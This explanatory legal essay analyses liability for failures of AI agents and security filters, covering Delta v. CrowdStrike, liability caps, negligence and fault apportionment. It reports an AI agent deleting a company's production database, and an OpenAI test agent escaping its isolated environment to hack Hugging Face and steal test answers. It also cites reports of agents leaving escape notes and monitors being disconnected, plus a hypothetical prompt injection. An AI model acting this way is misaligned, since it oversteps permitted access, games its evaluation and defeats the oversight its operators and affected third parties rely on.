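In *Delta Air Lines v. CrowdStrike*, a pending case in Georgia, the protective software itself stopped the customer's legitimate work, whereas the alarm companies had failed to stop intruders and fires. CrowdStrike's Falcon runs on customers' computers and watches for attacks. On July 19, 2024, the company released an update with mismatched data fields, which made Falcon read memory outside its permitted range and crash Windows on more than eight million computers. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but crashed machines still needed repair, and Delta had to reset about 40,000 servers by hand. Reuters reported in *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025) that the outage made Delta cancel 7,000 flights.

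Delta put its loss from the CrowdStrike outage at $500 million in lost revenue and extra costs. CrowdStrike's lawyer replied that the company's liability should be less than $10 million, according to the Associated Press' *Delta and CrowdStrike clash over $500 million outage blame* (2024). The difference comes from the companies' June 2022 contract. According to the encyclopedia article *Delta Air Lines v. Crowdstrike*, the contract caps liability at twice what Delta paid for the subscription term and excludes lost revenue, lost profits and other consequential loss. Neither limit applies to gross negligence or wilful misconduct.

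Delta Air Lines (2024) therefore alleged gross negligence as well as breach of contract. It also alleged fraud, computer trespass (entering someone's computer system without permission) and several other wrongs. CrowdStrike asked the court to dismiss most of the case, arguing that Delta was presenting a contract dispute as a tort.

On May 16, 2025, Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe let Delta's gross negligence claim against CrowdStrike continue. Delta had alleged that CrowdStrike would have found the error by testing the update on a single computer, and CrowdStrike's president had publicly admitted to doing something "horribly wrong". AirlineGeeks' *Judge Says Delta Can Sue Company Linked to 2024 Computer Outage* quotes the judge stressing that she was applying the "indulgent standards" of this early stage, when a court assumes that the claimant's allegations are true, so Delta must still prove them.

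The trespass claim also survived, because Delta alleged that it had opted out of automatic updates and received this one anyway. The judge rejected the fraud claim over statements made before the 2022 contract, but allowed a narrower claim that CrowdStrike had allegedly made a false promise not to install an unauthorised "back door" in Delta's systems. Delta had already withdrawn its claims for product liability and unfair business practices, according to CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta's Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike*.

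CrowdStrike's lawyer predicted that the ruling would limit Delta to a few million dollars, according to CRN, though some news coverage suggested that this was the ruling's effect. The judge rejected Delta's general arguments against the economic loss rule. She called the two companies "successful, sophisticated business entities" that could have contracted out of the rule, as quoted in Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta's $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike*. That will make it harder for Delta to recover financial losses in tort. But the contract has its own exception for gross negligence, so Delta could still recover far more than the cap if it proves that CrowdStrike was grossly negligent.

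CrowdStrike also disputes how much of Delta's loss it caused. It blames Delta's old computer systems and Delta's refusal of help. American Airlines, by comparison, had resumed most operations by the same evening. Even without a cap on liability, a claimant generally cannot recover losses it could reasonably have avoided.

As far as CrowdStrike's filings show, no court has yet ruled on whether the company was grossly negligent. In its report for the quarter ending April 30, 2026, CrowdStrike described the Delta case as still in discovery, when each side must hand over evidence. The report also says that on May 20 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of a separate lawsuit by airline passengers against CrowdStrike. The trial judge had held that federal airline law overrides such claims. Delta's passengers are also suing the airline, and a federal judge revived some of their claims in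 January 2026, as Caulder reported in *Delta Customers Get Green Light For Tweaked IT Outage Suit* (2026).

A cap limits what a vendor owes its customers, but not what it spends on lawyers and other consequences of a failure. CrowdStrike's *Commitments and Contingencies*, a note in its annual report, puts expenses related to the outage at about $178 million over the two financial years to January 2026, after insurance. The company describes its settlement offers to customers as immaterial in amount and expects insurance to cover all of them.

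The case is only a partial guide to wrongful blocks, because Falcon crashed and stopped everything rather than mistaking Delta's work for an attack. If a filter wrongly holds one genuine deposit, a court is unlikely to call that gross negligence, since the vendor expects errors of that kind and the customer accepted them. The comparison is much closer if a bad update makes a filter hold every payment for every customer. Most of the loss would then probably be lost business, which the standard exclusions are written to cover, so the customer would need an exception that lifts those exclusions as well as the cap. Delta's contract has such an exception, but HiddenLayer's does not.

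The trespass claim may not apply to many filters either. Falcon runs on the customer's machines, but a filter that receives proposed actions over the internet runs on the vendor's own machines, which the vendor can update without trespassing.

### The reasonableness test in English law

English courts can refuse to enforce a cap under the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, though English law has no general rule that gross negligence defeats a cap. When a business buys on a supplier's written standard terms, the supplier can rely on a term that limits its liability for breach of contract only if it proves the term was reasonable. The court considers what the parties knew, or should have known, when they made the contract, not how large the loss turned out to be. If the cap is a fixed sum, the court must also consider the supplier's resources and whether it could have bought insurance.

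In *St Albans City and District Council v. International Computers Ltd*, a council had bought software to administer a local tax. An error in the software overstated the population by almost 3,000, so the council set the tax too low and lost about £1.3 million. The contract limited the supplier's liability to £100,000, but the trial judge found this cap unreasonable. The supplier was a large company with £50 million of insurance, the council had little bargaining power, and nobody could justify the choice of £100,000. The judge also thought it fairer for an insured company to bear the loss, and spread the cost of insurance across its customers, than for local taxpayers to bear it. In 1996 the Court of Appeal reduced the damages but agreed that the cap was unreasonable.

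English judges have since been more willing to hold businesses to the terms they agreed to. In *Watford Electronics v. Sanderson* (2001), a mail-order company claimed about £5.5 million over a failed computer system. The Court of Appeal enforced a cap equal to the price of the system, and an exclusion of indirect loss, because the companies had similar bargaining power and had negotiated the contract. The court thought the companies could judge better than it could whether the terms were fair.

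A British retailer with a filter contract under English law would fall between these cases. Like the council, it probably bought on published terms that it could not change, and the vendor may well have insurance. But a cap of a year's fees is clearly tied to the price, unlike the £100,000 cap, and the retailer could have chosen another vendor or insured itself. If other vendors offered higher caps for more money and the retailer chose the cheaper product, it would probably lose the argument.

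If the retailer won, the cap would no longer apply, because the court cannot replace it with a fairer figure. This gives vendors a reason to offer caps they can justify. The retailer would still have to prove that the vendor broke the contract. Vendors can generally avoid the test by choosing another country's law, unless they imposed that choice wholly or mainly to evade the Act. EU product liability law is stricter because it does not let a manufacturer contract out of its liability to an injured person.

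### What would count as gross negligence in a filter vendor?

An ordinary miss by the filter would not prove gross negligence in New York. The alarm cases suggest that a customer also cannot prove it merely by showing that a competitor's filter catches more fraud, or that an expert would have designed the product differently. Because software has no state of mind, the customer must show that the vendor's people were reckless, based on what they knew and did.

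The strongest example is a known fault that the vendor neither repairs nor reveals. Suppose the vendor's logs had shown for six weeks that its filter skipped the check on bank details whenever an invoice arrived as a scanned image. Engineers discussed the fault, but nobody repaired it or told customers to review those invoices by hand. These facts are very close to those in *Abacus*. A warning would have taken almost no effort and would have let the retailer protect itself.

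All AI filters have known failures, so a vendor is not reckless merely because it knows its filter's general error rate, particularly if it has published that rate. A customer that knows how often a filter misses can decide which payments still need a person's approval. Knowing about a specific, repeatable fault is stronger evidence of recklessness. Anthropic strengthened auto mode after Apollo Research's attacks on it, so the remaining misses do not suggest recklessness. A vendor that ignored the same findings for months while assuring customers that its filter had no known weaknesses would face a much greater risk of liability, possibly including a fraud claim.

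Releasing an untested update could also lead a court to refuse to enforce a limit, although *Delta* has so far established only that such a claim can survive an early challenge. The result may depend on which state's law applies. A Georgia statute defines gross negligence as the absence of even slight diligence, and a vendor that ran no test may meet that definition more easily than New York's standard, which usually requires conduct close to intentional wrongdoing.

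A careful vendor would also test an update for wrongful blocks. When Yang and colleagues gave Claude Code's filter a stronger model, its misses fell but its wrongful blocks rose almost sixfold. A vendor that tested only harmful actions would have seen a clear improvement and might have sent the update to every customer. That is probably ordinary negligence, because the vendor did run a test. Releasing the update to a few customers first would be an easy way to catch the problem, and Delta alleges in its complaint that CrowdStrike skipped this step.

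The retailer lost $400,000 when the filter allowed the fraudulent payment, and the contract caps the vendor's liability at $60,000. If the filter examined the invoice and misjudged it, no exception applies, and the retailer may not recover even the $60,000. If the invoice was a scanned image and the vendor had hidden the fault for six weeks, the retailer has a good argument that the cap should not apply. Under HiddenLayer's terms, it would still have to show that the $400,000 was a direct loss, because the exclusion of consequential loss would remain. If the vendor had released an untested update the night before, the retailer could make the same argument, but it would be weaker.

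The exception may still be of little practical use to a business of this size. Proving gross negligence would raise the retailer's maximum recovery by $340,000. If the chance of success were one in four, that increase would be worth $85,000 on average, and a long dispute over a vendor's internal records could easily cost more. Delta can afford years of discovery because it has nearly half a billion dollars at stake. The retailer would more likely use evidence of a hidden fault to negotiate a settlement above the cap.

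## When a harmful action gets through, who was negligent?

The client whose database the agent deleted never agreed to the filter vendor's or the model provider's liability cap, so those caps generally don't limit what it can claim in negligence. But the client must prove more than it would in a contract claim. It must show that the defendant owed it a duty of care, breached that duty by failing to take reasonable care, and caused a kind of loss that negligence law compensates.

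The client does not have to prove negligence to recover the $700,000 from the retailer, which owes it under their contract even if it was careful. Negligence matters more if the retailer cannot pay, because the client will then seek the money from the vendor or the model provider. It also matters to people who have no contract with the deployer. When PocketOS lost its database in April 2026, the rental businesses had a contract with PocketOS, but the people who had made reservations with those businesses presumably did not.

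### Why the agent's acts count as the deployer's

Under vicarious liability, an employer must pay for harm that an employee carelessly causes at work, even if the employer chose, trained and supervised that employee well. The rule requires the employee to have committed a legal wrong, which software cannot do because it is not a legal person. A deployer might therefore argue that it isn't liable because it was careful and the agent acted on its own.

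Air Canada tried a version of this argument in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided in 2024. After a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that passengers could apply within 90 days of buying a ticket. But the airline gave no such refunds after travel, as another page of the site explained. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot had told Moffatt. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. It held that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages.

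The decision does not bind other courts, and Air Canada offered no evidence about how its chatbot worked. But the reasoning extends easily to agents. If a company is responsible for what its software tells a customer, it is hard to see why it would escape responsibility for software it has authorised to delete files.

California's AB 316, which took effect on January 1, 2026, puts part of this principle into statute. It applies to anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed the claimant. The news site Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) quotes the central rule, under which "it shall not be a defense" that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The statute removes only that defence, so the client would still have to prove its case, and the retailer could still dispute causation or foreseeability, or blame another company.

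An agent's mistake can therefore have a different legal result from the same mistake by a person. If a clerk at the retailer carelessly misread an instruction and erased the database, the retailer would be vicariously liable however well it was managed. If an agent misreads the instruction, the client has to show that the retailer's staff were careless, for example in the permissions they granted or the checks they skipped. If the staff took every reasonable precaution, the negligence claim fails.

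The lawyer Donald Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk that agents pose to third parties. This is a practical problem because published error rates show that even carefully built filters miss some harmful actions. Strict liability would let victims recover without proving negligence. But the law professor Ryan Calo, interviewed for Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, thinks courts are unlikely to impose it on AI makers under current law, at least if they regard AI as socially useful. Claimants would then have to show negligence in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards, while norms about reasonable practice are still emerging.

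A claimant can sometimes prove carelessness without access to the inside of the model. Anat Lior, another law professor, told Axios that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court may reasonably infer fault from that fact alone. Courts traditionally draw this inference when the accident is a kind that rarely happens if people are careful. The inference would suit a case where a filter let through a command its rules flatly prohibited, but it suits an ordinary misjudgement less well, because the vendor can point to published error rates and argue that some misses happen no matter how careful it is.

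### The Hand formula

To decide whether the retailer was careless, a court would look at the precautions it left out. American lawyers often start with a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A barge broke loose in New York Harbor after a tug's crew had handled its lines, and drifted against a tanker whose propeller tore a hole in it. It sank with its cargo of flour. The barge's attendant had been ashore for 21 hours, and somebody on board could have reported the leak in time to save it. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that the owner's duty depended on the probability *P* of an accident, the size of the loss *L* and the burden *B* of taking precautions. It is negligent to omit a precaution if

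*B* < *P* × *L*.

Hand concluded that the owner should have had somebody aboard during working hours, so the owner bore part of the loss. Few precautions remove a risk completely, so it is more useful to compare a precaution's cost with the expected loss it prevents.

Suppose the retailer's agent has a 5% chance each year of deleting the client's database, which would cause a $700,000 loss. The expected loss is $35,000 a year. A filter that misses 17% of harmful actions, as auto mode did in Anthropic's own test, would prevent 83% of that, or $29,050. The filter costs $60,000 a year. If the agent proposes 100,000 actions a year and the filter wrongly blocks 0.4% of them, the 400 interruptions add $10,000 at $25 each. Alternatively, a separate backup that the agent cannot reach would cost $5,000 a year and reduce the loss from a deletion to $50,000.

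| Precaution | Cost per year | Expected loss prevented | Negligent to omit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate backup | $5,000 | $32,500 | Yes |
| Buying a filter, no backup | $70,000 | $29,050 | No |
| Buying a filter, no backup, four such databases | $70,000 | $116,200 | Yes |
| Making a filter already bought block actions, no backup | $10,000 | $29,050 | Yes |
| The same, with a backup | $10,000 | $2,075 | No |
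| Blocking deletions only, with a backup | $100 | $2,075 | Yes |

The last row assumes that 1,000 of the agent's 100,000 actions are deletions, so that the filter wrongly blocks four.

All these probabilities and costs are invented, and a real court would rarely have good estimates of them. Judges usually ask juries whether the defendant took reasonable care, without giving them a formula. But the example suggests that a court should not treat the lack of a filter as negligent in itself, because a backup is much cheaper here and prevents slightly more expected loss. A backup would not undo a payment to a fraudster or a leak of confidential files, so a deployer has a stronger reason to buy a filter for an agent that makes payments or handles such files.

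The example also depends on how often the filter wrongly blocks deletions. Yang and colleagues measured a rate of 37% on ambiguous tasks. At that rate, the filter would block 370 of the agent's 1,000 legitimate deletions, at a cost of $9,250, and the retailer could reasonably refuse to let it block deletions. The rate was 2% when the permitted scope was stated. The filter would then block 20 legitimate deletions, at a cost of $500. Writing down what an agent may delete is therefore one of the cheapest precautions, and it also makes blocking worthwhile.

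### Is detect-only mode careless?

The retailer might answer that many companies run their agents without a filter, or with one that only raises alerts. Judge Hand rejected this kind of defence in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). A gale had sunk two coal barges, each towed by a different tug. The tugs had no working radios, so their crews missed weather reports that had led other tugs to take shelter. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but a suitable set was cheap, and Hand held the owners liable. He wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, and that courts must ultimately decide what care requires.

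Common practice is still evidence of what is reasonable, and it can help either side. Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code, so a company that turns it off departs from what most users will have. But a retailer has a good defence if it followed CrowdStrike's advice to start with monitoring and spent a month learning how often the filter would interrupt legitimate work. Its defence is much weaker if it left the filter in detect-only mode for a year because nobody remembered to change it.

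An alert can reasonably replace a block only if somebody can act on it in time. An alert may be enough for a payment that the bank holds until the next morning. The deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds, which was too fast for any employee to read an alert and intervene. Asking a person to approve each command gives more time but is not obviously safer, because the testers in Anthropic's study stopped only 13.6% of the planted dangerous commands.

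Detect-only mode also makes causation easy to prove. If the log contains an alert for the command that erased the database, the client can show that the filter would have stopped it if the retailer had switched blocking on. Causation is harder to prove against a company with no filter, because the client must show a more than 50% chance that a filter would have worked. Anthropic's figure of 83% could meet that standard, but the result from the ambiguous tasks would not, because auto mode stopped only 46% of the actions it should have. Better evidence would be the recorded command itself, which an expert could run through the filter as it was on the day of the loss.

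A retailer might face a similar argument if it kept Copilot Studio's default setting, which lets actions proceed when the checking service doesn't respond. Changing the setting costs nothing, but an outage at the checking service would then stop the agent's work completely. Keeping the default is probably reasonable for routine email but harder to defend for payments and deletions.

The PocketOS deletion raises questions about permissions and backups that apply with or without a filter. A court would want to know why a coding agent could delete the production database and its backups with one call, and whether PocketOS kept a copy where that call could not reach it. It might also ask why Cursor let the agent run the command without approval, and why Railway's system did not require confirmation before deleting backups. Live Science's account comes from PocketOS's founder, who has an interest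 in blaming the suppliers, and the entry in the OECD's incident monitor does not assign fault.

The agent also wrote a confession, which gave Live Science its headline, but the confession is weak evidence of negligence. The model generated it in reply to a question about the deletion, and it may not describe what led the model to act. Logs, permissions and records of what engineers knew would be more useful.

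### OpenAI's test without its usual filters

In July 2026, OpenAI deliberately ran an agent without its usual filters while testing the agent's hacking ability. The agent ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased OpenAI model. On August 3, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 other state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI's chief executive about the incident. According to their letter, the agent operated "without production classifiers", which would ordinarily stop the models from pursuing high-risk cyber activity. It was supposed to be in an isolated environment, but it exploited a software vulnerability, reached the internet and spent days breaking into Hugging Face, an AI hosting platform, to steal the answers to the test. The attorneys general cite Hugging Face's count of more than 17,000 "attacker actions" and say OpenAI worked out that its own agent was responsible only after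 Hugging Face had detected the intrusion and reported it to the FBI.

Switching off a filter for such a test is not necessarily careless, because OpenAI would learn little about how well a model can hack if a filter stopped it from trying. But removing one safeguard raises the probability of harm, so a reasonable company would take more care with those that remain, which in this case were the isolated environment and the monitoring. The attorneys general accuse OpenAI of failing to confirm that the environment was isolated. They also cite press reports that an agent had earlier left notes explaining how agents could escape OpenAI's internal constraints, and that monitoring systems had been disconnected in some earlier tests. If those reports are accurate, OpenAI would have difficulty arguing that nobody could have foreseen the escape.

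The letter relies on public reporting, and its authors had not yet investigated. Several legal steps followed:

| Date in 2026 | Who acted | What they did | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 3 | 15 state attorneys general | Told OpenAI to keep documents and stop such tests | Possible breaches of consumer-protection and data-privacy law |
| August 24 | Alabama | Announced a subpoena | State consumer-protection law |
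| Late September | California | Served a subpoena | Formal investigation opened in August |
| September 29 | Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology | Sued OpenAI | State computer-crime law |
| November 12 | Four nonprofits | Complaint against five AI companies | State unfair-competition law |
| November 16 | California | Sued OpenAI | Unfair competition and public nuisance |

The Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) and the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) confirm the two state investigations. Neither announcement reports a finding that OpenAI broke the law.

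Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court over the Hugging Face hack. It alleges that roughly 700 agents took part, stole credentials and uploaded malicious files, according to ABC News' *AI safety group sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). LASST relies on a California statute against accessing computers "knowingly and without permission", and cites AB 316 to counter the argument that the agents, not OpenAI, did the hacking. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit", according to Bot Mutiny.

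LASST may find knowledge harder to prove than carelessness. According to the attorneys general, OpenAI did not know about the intrusion while it was happening. LASST's answer, as summarised in Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*, is that OpenAI knew its agents were running amok without proper safeguards. A court would have to decide whether that general knowledge amounts to knowingly accessing Hugging Face's computers. AB 316 stops OpenAI from blaming the agents' autonomy, but LASST would still have to prove the knowledge that the computer-crime statute requires. In a negligence claim, it would be enough that OpenAI should have known.

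The most detailed official allegations are in the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, it says, OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had already escaped, broke its own internal policies, and admitted that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. These claims resemble the breach and foreseeability parts of a negligence case, but the state is suing over unfair competition and public nuisance (conduct that harms the public at large). It asks for penalties and a change in OpenAI's conduct, but not for compensation for Hugging Face.

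OpenAI replied that California "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, according to Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026). There is some evidence that the problem is widespread. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*, reports that METR and other testing organisations have told Congress that many leading AI companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or on prompts to restrain them. In a negligence case, the claimant would have a good reply in *The T.J. Hooper*, under which a practice can be careless even if the whole industry follows it.

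A separate group of nonprofits treats the problem as industry-wide. *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), by Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and The Alliance for Secure AI, names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX as defendants. It describes incidents that include unauthorised access to an Australian government healthcare database and a false report to the Philadelphia police, and alleges that no reliable method exists to control these systems. That allegation supports the nonprofits' request for a court order, but it would complicate a negligence claim. If no precaution would have worked, the claimant cannot show that a missing precaution caused the harm, and would have to argue that releasing or testing the model at all was careless.

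### What the model provider owes outsiders

OpenAI ran the July test itself, so it was both the model provider and the deployer. In the case of the allowed deletion, the provider supplied only the model and the retailer decided which files the agent could reach, so the client's claim against the provider is weaker than Hugging Face's claim against OpenAI would be.

American manufacturers have owed a duty of care to people beyond their direct buyers since *MacPherson v. Buick Motor Co.* (1916), in which a driver who had bought a car from a dealer sued the manufacturer after a defective wheel collapsed. English law reached a similar position in *Donoghue v. Stevenson* (1932), after a woman fell ill from ginger beer that a friend had bought her. Both cases concerned personal injury. A court might extend this duty to the makers of AI models, but besides foreseeability it would consider how closely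 the maker's conduct was connected with the loss and whether somebody else could have prevented it more easily.

The client will find foreseeability easier to prove than breach. Anthropic has published accounts of its models taking overeager actions, and recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems, so it could hardly claim that it couldn't foresee an agent deleting a database. But these warnings also help Anthropic argue that it didn't breach its duty, because it told deployers about a risk they could control. The retailer knows when it holds a client's only copy of a database, while the provider usually does not.

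To prove breach, the client would have to show more than that the model made a mistake. It would have a good argument if the provider had released the model without testing it for destructive commands. It would have a better one if tests had shown that the model often ignored instructions not to delete files, and the provider had still advertised it as safe to leave unattended. The evidence would be in the provider's internal documents, which is one reason the state subpoenas to OpenAI could later matter to private claimants.

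The provider would also argue that the retailer caused the loss by giving the agent too much access. Another party's carelessness does not usually break the chain of causation if it was foreseeable, and a provider can easily foresee that deployers will grant broad permissions. AB 316 bars the provider from blaming the model's autonomy but still allows it to blame the retailer. Lior told Axios that the leading AI labs are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, and that companies hosting or deploying models may also deserve a share. Her view is persuasive for an agent that hacks its way out of a test, but less so for the allowed deletion, because the retailer could have prevented most of the harm with a backup.

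### What the filter vendor owes outsiders

The client's complaint is that the filter vendor failed to stop somebody else's agent from deleting data, and courts have long been reluctant to make a company liable to outsiders for failing to protect them. In *H.R. Moch Co. v. Rensselaer Water Co.* (1928), a water company had promised a city to supply its fire hydrants, but it failed to provide enough pressure during a fire, and a warehouse burned down. New York's highest court rejected the warehouse owner's claim. Judge Benjamin Cardozo reasoned that the company had at most denied the owner a benefit, and that a duty to everyone in the city would expose it to enormous liability. A filter vendor would make the same argument against owing a duty to every person whose data its customers hold.

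The client's best answer is section 324A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a summary of American law by the American Law Institute that many courts follow. It applies to a company that provides a service to one party and should recognise that the service is necessary to protect another party or that party's property. If the company performs the service carelessly, it can be liable for the physical harm that results, provided that at least one of these conditions is met:

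- its carelessness increased the risk of harm;
- it had taken over a duty that its customer owed to the person harmed;
- the harm occurred because its customer or the person harmed relied on the service.

An ordinary miss does not increase the risk, because the client is no worse off than if the retailer had never bought a filter. The vendor probably has not taken over the retailer's duty either. New York courts generally ask whether a contractor has entirely displaced its customer's duty, and HiddenLayer, for instance, describes its product as a supplement to the customer's wider security programme. The client has a more promising argument if the retailer relied on the filter, for example by no longer requiring an employee to approve every deletion once the filter was installed. The client could then argue that the database would have survived if the retailer had kept that rule. The client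 need not have known that the filter existed, because the retailer's reliance is enough.

The client must still prove that the vendor was careless. A vendor that tested its filter properly and missed a difficult case probably wasn't careless. Facts that would show gross negligence, such as engineers hiding a known fault for six weeks, would also show ordinary negligence. A less serious failure, such as releasing an update without checking that the filter still recognised common deletion commands, might show ordinary negligence as well.

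*Mobley v. Workday*, a federal case in California, suggests another way to hold a vendor liable. Workday sells software that employers use to screen job applicants. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's system without success, and alleged that the software discriminated by race, age and disability. Workday argued that it was not the employer. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin let the case continue because Mobley had plausibly alleged that employers had delegated to Workday their traditional job of rejecting or advancing candidates. She distinguished software that recommends whom to reject or advance from a tool that only applies an employer's criteria. In May 2025, she allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join a collective claim for age discrimination. Neither ruling found that Workday had discriminated.

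On that reasoning, a filter that applies the retailer's own rule, such as "never delete client files", resembles a simple tool. A filter that determines whether a deletion is safe without such a rule replaces a judgement that the retailer's staff used to make. This comparison helps the client argue that the vendor played an active part. But Lin was interpreting discrimination statutes that cover an employer's agents, and no such statute makes a filter vendor responsible for a retailer's duty of care. *Mobley* may also be more relevant to wrongful blocks, because a rejected applicant resembles a customer whose genuine payment the filter stops.

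### Deleted data and purely financial loss

Even a client that proves duty, breach and causation may lose under the economic loss rule if its harm was purely financial. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), a huge leak from a storage facility near Los Angeles drove thousands of residents from their homes, and local businesses lost customers. The California Supreme Court held that the businesses could not recover lost income in negligence because they had suffered no injury or property damage. The court saw no sensible way to decide which of the many people who lost money should be compensated.

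California makes an exception for some special relationships. In *J'Aire Corp. v. Gregory* (1979), a county hired a contractor to renovate an airport building, and the work ran late. The court allowed the restaurant inside to sue the contractor for lost business, although they had no contract, because the renovation was intended to benefit the restaurant and the loss was easy to foresee. A client could use this case if the retailer had bought the filter specifically to protect that client's database and the vendor knew it. The argument is much weaker for a general-purpose filter that thousands of companies use.

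The client would prefer to argue that the deletion damaged its property, which would avoid the economic loss rule and could satisfy section 324A's requirement of physical harm. American courts have disagreed in insurance cases about whether losing data is physical damage. In *American Guarantee v. Ingram Micro* (2000), a federal judge in Arizona held that a power cut caused "physical damage" to a computer system when it wiped programming from the system's memory. In *Ward General Insurance Services v. Employers Fire* (2003), a California appeals court held that a company had no direct physical loss when its database disappeared during an update. Both courts were interpreting insurance policies, so neither decision settles what counts as damage in negligence.

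English courts draw a similar line. In *Spartan Steel v. Martin* (1973), contractors carelessly cut a power cable and stopped a factory's furnace. The factory recovered £368 for the damaged metal and £400 for the lost profit on it, but not the £1,767 in profit on four further batches it could not process. If an English court treated the deleted database as damaged property, the client might recover the cost of rebuilding it and some of the profit that depended on it. But in *Your Response v. Datateam* (2014), the Court of Appeal held that an electronic database was not tangible property that a company could possess. That case concerned a supplier's right to hold on to a customer's data until the customer paid, and a court could distinguish it, particularly if the deletion altered a disk that the client owned.

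The client's database was on the retailer's systems, which weakens the argument about the disk. Unless a court accepts that the data itself was property, or that the vendor had a special relationship with the client, the $700,000 is a purely financial loss. The client would then have no negligence claim against the vendor or the model provider, even if both were careless. Its recovery would depend on its contract with the retailer and the retailer's ability to pay.

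## How is the loss divided when several parties are at fault?

If a court accepts that the deleted database was property, the client may be able to prove negligence against several companies. A jury (in England, a judge) then assigns each party a percentage of the fault. American states have different rules for converting those percentages into the amount each party owes, and the differences matter most when one of the companies cannot pay.

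Suppose the deletion cost the client $100,000 instead of the earlier $700,000. The jury assigns 60% of the fault to the retailer, which gave the agent too much access and kept no separate backup. It assigns 20% to the filter vendor, which released an update without checking that the filter still recognised common deletion commands. It assigns 10% each to the model provider, which advertised its model as safe to leave unattended despite poor test results, and the client, which ignored the retailer's advice to keep its own copy.

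These percentages generally don't affect the client's contract claim against the retailer.

### When the claimant is partly to blame

Under comparative fault, the court reduces the claimant's damages by the claimant's share of the fault, so the client could recover up to $90,000. Under the older rule, contributory negligence, a claimant who was even 1% at fault recovers nothing. England replaced that rule in 1945, but Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina, Virginia and Washington, D.C., still use it, according to *Contributory Negligence/Comparative Fault Laws in All 50 States* (2018, updated June 2026), a chart by the law firm Matthiesen, Wickert & Lehrer.

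Ten states generally apply comparative fault without a threshold, so a claimant who was 99% at fault can still recover 1% of its loss. Another 35 have a threshold. Ten of these bar claimants who were at least 50% at fault, and 25 bar those who were more than 50% at fault. Florida adopted a threshold in 2023 and Louisiana in January 2026. Supporters argue that at some point people are responsible for their own harm. In The Wall Street Journal's *Comparative-Negligence Laws & Car-Accident Claims* (2026), the law professor Nora Freeman Engstrom described the objection as a "knife-edge problem", in which a claimant who was 49.9% at fault may recover a large sum while one who was 50.1% at fault gets nothing.

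### When one of the companies cannot pay

Under several liability, each defendant pays only its own percentage of the loss. Under joint and several liability, the client can collect the whole $90,000 from any one of the three companies, which can then usually recover the others' shares through a contribution claim. Matthiesen, Wickert & Lehrer's *Joint and Several Liability and Contribution Laws in All 50 States* (2018, updated June 2026) counts 14 states with several liability and seven with joint and several liability. The other 29 mix the two, typically by making a defendant liable for the whole amount only if its share of the fault reaches a set level. The Texas Legislature's *Civil Practice and Remedies Code* sets that level at more than 50%.

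If everyone can pay, these rules lead to the same result once the companies have settled their contribution claims. The retailer pays $60,000, the vendor $20,000 and the provider $10,000. The results differ if a company is insolvent:

| Who cannot pay | Rule | Retailer pays | Vendor pays | Provider pays | Client receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retailer | Several | $0 | $20,000 | $10,000 | $30,000 |
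| Retailer | Texas rule | $0 | $20,000 | $10,000 | $30,000 |
| Retailer | Joint and several | $0 | $60,000 | $30,000 | $90,000 |
| Retailer | Reallocation | $0 | $50,000 | $25,000 | $75,000 |
| Vendor | Several | $60,000 | $0 | $10,000 | $70,000 |
| Vendor | Texas rule | $80,000 | $0 | $10,000 | $90,000 |
| Vendor | Joint and several | $77,143 | $0 | $12,857 | $90,000 |
| Vendor | Reallocation | $75,000 | $0 | $12,500 | $87,500 |

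The reallocation rows follow the Uniform Comparative Fault Act, a 1977 model law that divides an insolvent party's share among everyone else at fault, including the claimant, in proportion to their own shares. Under the Texas rule, the retailer is liable for the whole amount, but this doesn't help the client if the retailer cannot pay. Joint and several liability protects the client best, but it makes a vendor with 20% of the fault pay 60% of the loss.

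Seven states have full joint and several liability, and four of them are also the only states that still bar claimants who are partly at fault from recovering. In Virginia, a blameless client could collect its entire loss from the model provider, but this client, at 10% fault, would get nothing from anyone. Alabama also generally doesn't allow wrongdoers to seek contribution from each other, so the company the client chooses to sue may bear the whole loss.

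An attacker's involvement can also change the division. Suppose an unknown attacker had planted an instruction in a document that tricked the agent into deleting the database. According to Bloomberg Law's *Contributory Negligence and Apportionment of Fault*, some states let juries assign fault to third parties, but others don't. Texas lets juries do this even when the third party is an unidentified criminal. If the jury gave the attacker 40% and reduced every other share in proportion, the retailer's share would fall to 36%, too low for joint liability. The client could then collect only $54,000, even if all three companies were solvent.

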